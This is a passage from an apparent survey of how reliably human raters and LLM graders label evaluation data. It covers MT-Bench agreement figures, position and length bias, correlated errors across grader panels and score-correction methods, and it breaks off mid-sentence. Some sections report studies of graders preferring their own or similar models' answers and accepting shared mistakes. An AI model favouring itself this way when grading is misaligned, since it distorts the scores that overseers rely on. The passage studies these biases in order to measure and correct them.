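To find out whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones, they look at who accepts whose labels. If some items confuse everyone and raters otherwise behave alike, a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If certain raters consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, they may be reading the items in different ways. Chew and colleagues applied this test to the second round of VariErr, where each rater judged everyone's explanations, and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in the verdicts:

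| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The person judging the label | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of rater and judge | 0.23 |
| The rater who gave the label | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but the figures are mixed. By their own criteria, individual truths should make the variance for raters and pairs much larger than the variance for items, and here it is much smaller. The largest figure shows that some people judged explanations more strictly than others, but they may not have understood the sentences differently. With only four raters, the estimates for raters and pairs are rough.

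A separate analysis looked only at labels that raters later took back. Almost all the variation was between raters rather than between items. Chew and colleagues read this as further support for individual truths, but it may just mean that some people second-guess themselves more than others. They accept that two raters can agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training, and they present the test as evidence, not proof, of real differences in interpretation.

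### When several ratings are defensible

A single rater can also consider two answers to the same item reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two causes: the item may lack context, or the instructions may use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result rating indeterminacy and studies how it affects the choice of a model grader.

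Most rating tasks make people pick one answer, which hides whether they also found another answer reasonable. Suppose 100 raters judge a comment, and 40 say it is toxic while 60 say it isn't. All of them may have been sure, in which case only 40 would accept the label "toxic". Alternatively, 20 may have been sure it was toxic, 30 may have been sure it wasn't, and 50 may have found both answers reasonable, with 20 of those 50 picking "toxic" and 30 picking "not toxic". The votes are the same, but in this second case 70 raters would accept the label "toxic". A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters would accept as toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

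When both "toxic" and "not toxic" seem reasonable, people and model graders may choose differently. If people tend to answer "not toxic" and a model tends to answer "toxic", their forced choices will conflict even though both would accept either answer as reasonable. Another model may match people's forced choices but differ from them on which answers it would accept as reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. They asked each model both for a single answer and for every answer it considered reasonable. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single answers, and Mistral Small came second to last. The researchers also used all the reasonable answers to determine whether a text would be blocked or allowed, and scored the models on how often their decisions matched people's.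 On this measure, Mistral Small came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse. In the paper's final version, which has nine models, the largest loss from choosing a grader by its agreement with people's single answers is 31%.

However, the existing datasets held only single choices, so the researchers simulated people's other reasonable answers, under a range of assumptions about how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiment shows that forced choices can lead a developer to the wrong grader, but not how often this happens with real raters. The models are also old, so their ranking is of little use, though the problem doesn't depend on which models a developer compares.

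They prefer to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. A "tie" option serves the same purpose for preference votes on chat answers. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking raters to mark every reasonable answer. Developers who already have forced choices can collect both a forced choice and all reasonable answers for a small sample of items. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose a grader almost as well as with complete data.

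### Keep the distribution or settle on one answer?

Keeping all the votes is useful when the question is how people will react. A company that wants to know how many users a reply will upset needs the share of raters who found it unsafe, and may need that share for each group of users. Nie and colleagues recommend scoring models against the distribution of votes on language tasks too, because most of the remaining model errors in their tests were on items where people disagreed.

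But a distribution of labels includes mistakes as well as opinions. In the newspaper item, a quarter of the labels came from a misreading, and a model shouldn't get credit for predicting those labels. A reliable distribution is also expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per label, so 100 labels cost up to about $5 per item, not counting the cost of screening workers.

Adjudication, in which raters or experts discuss an item and agree on one answer, suits tasks where a fact or a written rule determines the answer, such as whether a post breaks a platform's policy. It can also bring out knowledge that a vote would miss. Munir and colleagues, who criticize forced consensus, cite work on hate speech in conflict zones where raters disagreed on up to 71% of cases and discussion among local experts supplied the missing context. An adjudicated label is less useful when the experts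 differ from the people the system will affect, as they may have in DICES.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. They can ask raters to review their own labels, remove those the raters no longer defend, and keep the rest as a distribution. Someone still has to set a threshold for turning the distribution into a decision, but that threshold can depend on the use. A children's app might block a reply that 20% of raters find unsafe, while a forum for adults might allow it.

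## Chat answers: checking model graders against human preferences

When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip or explain inflation, many answers can be good, so evaluators have no reference answer. They usually show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better, and the rater's choice becomes the ground truth. Since 2023, developers have increasingly given this job to model graders, which they justify mainly by showing that the models' choices agree with people's.

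### How MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena work

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests built on such choices. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the evaluator asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers from six models, which produced about 3,000 votes.

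On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer before learning which models wrote the two answers. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. These votes cover whatever people wanted to ask, but nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct.

A model grader can replace the voters in either test. It receives the question and both answers, then names a winner or declares a tie. It can also score each answer separately out of ten, which requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare.

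Evaluators then turn the choices into a ranking. The simplest way is to average each model's win rate against all the others. Automated arenas, where a model does the voting, use Elo ratings, according to Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Elo comes from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model's answer will beat the other's:

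expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points predicts that A will win 64% of the time. The software adjusts the ratings until the predicted win rates fit the observed choices as well as possible. A rating therefore summarizes what voters chose but doesn't show their reasons.

### The 2023 case for GPT-4 as a grader

To find out whether GPT-4 could stand in for the voters, Zheng and colleagues measured how often it made the same choice as a randomly picked person, and how often two people made the same choice as each other. On MT-Bench, they found:

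| Answers compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| First answers, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-ups, ties left out | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-ups, ties included | 66% | 67% |

They concluded that GPT-4 matched people about as well as people matched each other, and many developers have since relied on this result.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other when individual raters make random slips. If each rater picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, two raters will agree on 82% of the pairs, while a grader that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random rater on 90%.

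The 85% is high partly because it leaves out ties and includes some easy comparisons. Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model without any chat training.

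In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as the human voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. That is 68% agreement where both picked a winner, compared with 87% for GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in 2023. The methods differ because GPT-4.1 saw each pair only once, in random order, so choices that would have changed with the order reversed still counted. It also declared a tie on only about 4% of requests.

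### Position and length

Zheng and colleagues also tested model graders for position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to the graders in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and otherwise mostly favored whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict only 24% of the time. People would also have struggled to choose between some of these answers, so the test overstates position bias in ordinary comparisons.

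The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the grader twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This stops position from deciding the winner, but comparisons where the verdict changes with the order become ties.

To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and made them longer without adding information, by inserting a reworded copy of the list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

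GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to math questions it could solve by itself, apparently because the answers misled it. It did so in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the number fell to three. There was too little data to tell whether the graders also favored their own answers.

### Twenty-one graders in 2026

The largest follow-up, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 model graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. Besides MT-Bench, it used JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer, and RewardBench, where each pair has a chosen and a rejected answer.

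On MT-Bench, the model graders' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to correcting for chance and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

Most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa seems to come from ties. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people labeled as ties, while the kappa apparently includes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% with ties included in 2023. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only 10 points.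 The low kappas still show how badly graders and people match once ties count.

Kappa can also mislead by being low when raters almost always agree. If one rater prefers the plainer answer in all 50 pairs and another does so in 49, they agree on 98% of pairs, but their kappa is zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because most items in its test sets were expected to get the same label.

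The graders ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Small differences can move a grader several places on MT-Bench, where all 21 kappas fall within 0.14 of each other. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure different abilities, and a grader can be good at predicting which answer people prefer (MT-Bench) but bad at noticing which one is wrong (JudgeBench). A developer who picks a grader by its MT-Bench score may get one that is poor at checking correctness.

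Norman and colleagues also repeated the same comparisons several times to see how stable the verdicts were. Stable verdicts can still be biased, since a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias. To measure this bias, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and took the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins. For Qwen it was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

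Other graders had almost no position bias by this measure, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004). But a grader can score near zero and still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, if it switches toward the first answer as often as toward the second. The median grader changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so graders that reason before answering may do better.

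### Predicting the labels from surface form

All these comparisons treat the human or stored label as correct. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program can predict that label without judging quality. Their predictors used only surface features of the two answers, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters. They trained the predictors on part of each label set and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would be right half the time.

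| Label set | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Chosen or rejected answer | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Chosen or rejected answer | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Chosen or rejected answer | 54.7% |

They also audited a fifth set, HelpSteer2, but it contains ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.

On MT-Bench, then, a grader that agreed with people 67% of the time would not have shown that it could judge anything beyond surface form. GPT-4's 85% is well above that. But two people agree on only about 81% of the pairs without ties, so, if the figures are comparable, surface form alone is enough to get more than halfway from guessing to human agreement. Evaluators who report a grader's agreement with people should also report a surface predictor's score on the same labels, because the difference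 between the two scores is the useful evidence.

The predictors, however, were trained on each set's own labels, and what they learned mostly didn't carry over to other sets. A model grader without access to the labels can't use all the same patterns, though it may have similar biases.

Chen and colleagues can't say whether the MT-Bench voters largely preferred longer answers. Norman also found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. This would be puzzling if the voters did prefer longer answers, because a grader that usually agrees with them should also choose longer answers more often. Length may not be the main surface cue, or the correlation may fail to capture its effect. The correlation is also a different kind of test from the padded lists of 2023, which changed the length while keeping the content the same.

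RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove such cues. It was designed to keep graders from benefiting by favoring long answers, but the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of the released pairs, so graders benefit by favoring short ones instead. Grading by such cues came closest to chance on RM-Bench because it includes each answer in three styles and compares across them.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and asked seven model graders whether the claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or format. Others made the claim broader, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, by deleting "may". Three people, who didn't know which version was the original, confirmed which edits had changed the claim. The graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that left the claim unchanged, but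 changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the latter. These graders would therefore have scored well on a test that measured only consistency. Most of the seven were small, cheap models, and checking scientific claims is a different task from comparing chat answers.

### How stable are the human votes?

Feng and colleagues' test, SAGE, uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a grader compares every pair of answers in both orders. SAGE measures two kinds of inconsistency. The first is the share of pairs where the verdict fails to reverse when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, which measures circular preferences such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

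In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. The researchers also had 20 graduate-level raters compare answers to 50 of the questions:

| Pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

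Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard, but the human and model figures measure different things. Each model judged both orders of a pair and was compared with itself, while the two orders went to different people so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. The human figure therefore mixes position effects with ordinary disagreement between people, and one person judging both orders might have been more consistent. The amount of disagreement fits the older data. Raters on the hard questions gave matching verdicts 67% of the time, about as often as MT-Bench voters did when ties are included.

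A grader can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself and would get a perfect SAGE score. Still, among the 13 ordinary models tested, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on two other benchmarks, so the score is a reasonable first filter. Inconsistency fell by about 16% when a grader first wrote a rubric for the question and used it for every pair, which suggests that graders without a rubric apply different criteria to different pairs.

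When people disagree this much, a grader can't match all of them, and even a good one may not get a high agreement score. A developer needs to know how the grader compares with a typical human rater on the same items.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure for this comparison. A model may replace a rater if it matches the remaining raters about as well as the rater who was left out. For labels such as "A is better", the test works as follows:

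1. At least three raters label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The evaluator sets one rater aside. For each item, they work out what share of the remaining raters chose the model's label, and what share chose the absent rater's label.
3. They count the items on which the model did at least as well as the absent rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the model. An equal result counts for both.
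4. They subtract a margin from the rater's rate, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than what remains. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The margin subtracted from the expert's rate can change the result. Suppose a model and an expert do equally well on 140 of 200 items, the model does better on 20, and the expert does better on 40. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 160/200, or 0.80, and the expert's is 180/200, or 0.90. Subtracting a margin of 0.2 lowers the expert's rate to 0.70. The model then wins against this expert despite doing worse, so passing means that the model is good enough for its price.

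Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and results varied widely by task. In the main run, with a plain prompt, no model beat any of the three expert raters on MT-Bench, the benchmark used in the original case for model graders. This doesn't prove that the models were worse than the experts, because each expert had labeled only about 82 items, most items had just two labels, and a small sample makes it hard for any model to pass.

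The test requires the same people to label all the items, and many datasets don't meet this requirement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, drops it. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one of them with the model's label, and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a set margin, 10% by default. The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. On some datasets every model passed, and on others none did, so a model that passes on one task should still be tested on the next.

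### What passing does not show

A pass doesn't mean the labels are useful. If raters hardly agree, replacing one of them with almost anything makes little difference. In simulations, even a grader that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. In their data, raters choosing the better of two generated images or videos agreed less than that.

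A model that passes the test doesn't necessarily represent everyone. On one of the DICES sets of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool. When they ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latine raters.

The test also can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters, because the labels used to validate the grader come from the people it will replace, or people like them. If a model correctly flags a factual error that every rater missed, the test counts that item in the raters' favor. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for this kind of label, the ideal grader under their test always predicts the majority vote. Soboroff described the same ceiling for search labels.

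That circularity is harmless if the developer only wants to predict what users will prefer, because the votes are then what it is trying to predict. It matters when the developer treats a preferred answer as correct or helpful, since raters may themselves prefer a persuasive answer that is wrong.

To check whether a grader is correct, evaluators need evidence other than the votes. Omar and colleagues had such evidence for one dataset of small photographs, which had established labels as well as ratings from many people. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of them passed their test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Chat answers seldom come with established labels, but evaluators can edit an answer in a way that should change the verdict, such as by inserting a factual error, and check whether the grader's verdict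 changes.

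## When several model graders agree

A developer who doubts one model grader can ask several more and trust the verdict if they all agree. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a case where this failed. The item came from a test of current Australian clinical policy, including which services a doctor may bill to the public health insurance scheme. Eight AI systems agreed on an answer, and a model auditing the answer key agreed with them, but the primary source contradicted all nine. Epstein's report on the whole test, *AusClinBench* (2026), mentions a billing item, probably the same one, on which eight of nine models agreed with each other and against the source.

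Models can agree on a wrong answer because they all learned it from outdated material. Another item concerned a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models tested got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule, so almost any panel of these models would have confirmed that rule. When Epstein added the text of the current rule to the question, all 28 answered correctly.

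The models can also be right when the answer key is wrong. One question asked how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein had taken the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review. The Australian guideline changed in 2020 to five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old rule and were marked right.

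Epstein concludes that agreement among models is not evidence for or against an answer key. A majority against the key is still a good reason to reread the source, but it doesn't show that the key is wrong. Rereading would have exposed the rheumatic fever error. The corrected keys are also one doctor's reading of the rules, and independent reviewers have not yet checked them.

### Inferring the truth from agreement

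The simplest way to combine several verdicts is a majority vote. Suppose three graders each judge 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always make their mistakes on the same answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single grader.

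The second panel would look more trustworthy because its pass-or-fail verdicts are always unanimous. The independent graders would be unanimous on only 52% of answers, but they would be correct on 98.5% of those.

A majority vote gives every grader the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to accurate graders and needs no trusted labels. It alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each grader's error rates:

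1. Take the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with that guess to estimate its error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recompute the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one grader is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first passes an answer and the other two fail it. If half of all answers are correct, the odds that this one is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The method therefore gives the answer an 80% chance of being correct, even though two of the three graders failed it.

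Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the graders' errors are independent. Suppose that two of the three graders are copies of the same model, and that all three are right 80% of the time. The copies always form the majority, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100%. The third grader agrees with them on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²), so its estimated accuracy is 68%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, and the method ignores the third grader, the only independent one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that estimators of this kind fail when models share errors.

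### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

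The random baselines exaggerate the effect somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and unrelated test-takers would also tend to choose them. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. But a grader that would choose the same wrong option will pass it, whatever the reason.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on grading by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. Each of these graders scored weaker models too high because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them, and scored stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were mistaken. The simulation in which search systems re-ranked their results with their own grader was an extreme form of this problem.

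*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in the grading of free-text answers. The researchers measured the similarity of two models with a statistic that works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracy. Nine model graders judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's real accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%. All nine graders tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models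 become more capable.

An evaluator might respond by choosing graders from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors:

both accept = p₁ × p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

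When the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, these correlations mean that two models from the same family both accept 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accept 8.2%. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Choosing a more accurate second model helps more than choosing one from a different family. Halving the second model's error rate to 10% would reduce the pair's shared errors from 9.8% to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

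Some shared mistakes can be detected without trusted labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written verdicts. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right.

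### Nine graders and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI datasets, where the majority of 100 human labels served as ground truth. They also judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the graders' errors into a number of independent votes:

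effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

On the MNLI items, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine graders were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth about 2.6. The most strongly correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

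| Share of items right | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene method beat a plain majority vote on only one of the four datasets. The best single grader beat both methods on three, though an evaluator would need trusted labels to identify that grader.

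Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine graders agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, because ChaosNLI consists of items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which doesn't use these disputed labels.

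Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That comparison favors people, because the estimate draws labels for each item at random from the whole pool, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure, because a strong model may choose its own answer simply because the answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by having models choose between answers of equal quality:

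1. Twenty models each answered 100 questions.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores.
3. They treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25.
4. They counted how often each model chose its own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline from comparisons that left its own answers out. The baseline was meant to remove the effects of position and general style.

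In one pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer scored 9.25 and Kimi K2 Thinking's scored 9.375. A model that regularly picked its own answer from pairs like this would be showing self-preference.

Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably less biased toward their own answers, and some were more biased. Several showed this bias even though they could easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Having graders compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

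The test uses two model graders to decide which answers are equal in quality, but their scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in over half of cases. Three human experts also sorted 1,000 answers, deliberately chosen as close cases, into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, a model that chose its own answer may have noticed a real difference. If both graders undervalue the same strength, the method will also count a justified choice as bias.

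Many leaderboards leave the grader's own answers out of the ranking. This prevents the grader from favoring its own answers, but Goel and colleagues' results show that it can still favor models similar to itself.

### Correcting a score with a calibration set

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that every grader makes in a consistent way, so evaluators need a calibration set. It lets them estimate a grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it fails. The observed pass rate mixes correct answers that passed with wrong answers that passed:

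observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 and passes 60% of answers, the true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 50%.

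Without the correction, this grader overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, and its 40-point lead over the 50% model would look like 24 points.

The correction still works if the new model is right more often than the models in the calibration set, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that other common estimators become biased in this case. But a new model may make mistakes that are harder for the grader to spot. If specificity falls to 0.50, a model with a true rate of 50% will have an observed rate of 70%. An evaluator who still uses the old specificity of 0.70 will adjust this only to 67%. The evaluator can't detect the error from the calibration set, because it contains only the older models' mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore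 advise calibrating each combination of grader and graded model separately.

Small calibration sets also make the correction imprecise. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 50 of them wrong. An estimated specificity of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 0.83. Across that range, the corrected rate in the example runs from 37% to 59%, even if the sensitivity estimate is exact. If the 100 answers were a random sample of the new model's own answers, the evaluator could ignore the grader and count the correct ones, which would give an interval from about 40% to 60%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for several graders on Chatbot Arena. No grader was yet accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone on the same labeling budget, although stronger graders came closer.

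A small human sample is an even bigger problem when a developer has to show that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The same grader catches 70% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good answers, so a model that fails on exactly 10% of requests will appear to fail on 16% (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10). The observed rate must therefore be below 16%, and the test lowers this cutoff further to allow for errors in the estimates. With 10,000 labels from the grader and 100 from humans, ten of them for failures, the cutoff for a 5% risk of wrongly approving the model is about 10.7%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the small human sample. Even a flawless model would only just pass, because it would appear to fail on 10% of requests.

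### Combining human and model labels

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the grader's pass rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator takes the grader's pass rate on a large set of answers, then adds the human pass rate minus the grader's on a small set that both have labeled. Suppose the grader passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers from the same model, it passes 62% and human raters pass 51%. The human rate is 11 points lower, so the estimate is 49%. The 200 answers must be a random sample of that model's output, so the evaluator needs new human labels for each model.

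If the grader is poor, this estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the grader's labels less weight, or none if the labels are useless.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but let the error rates vary only within a range that the human labels make plausible. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias if the range is wrong. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that treated answers separately according to the grader's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

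### How many trusted labels a grader can save

A grader that usually agrees with the ground truth can still give scores with large errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader that agrees with the ground truth on 85% of answers can give a score up to 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it ranks two models in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 30 points.

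The ranking of the models can even reverse completely. Suppose a grader answers yes-or-no questions itself and uses its answers as the key. Suppose also that every model under test is right wherever the grader is right, and on some questions where the grader is wrong. Each of those extra right answers counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Trusted labels can remove this bias, and Dorner and colleagues ask how many of them a grader can replace. They prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, it can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half. The theorem assumes that:

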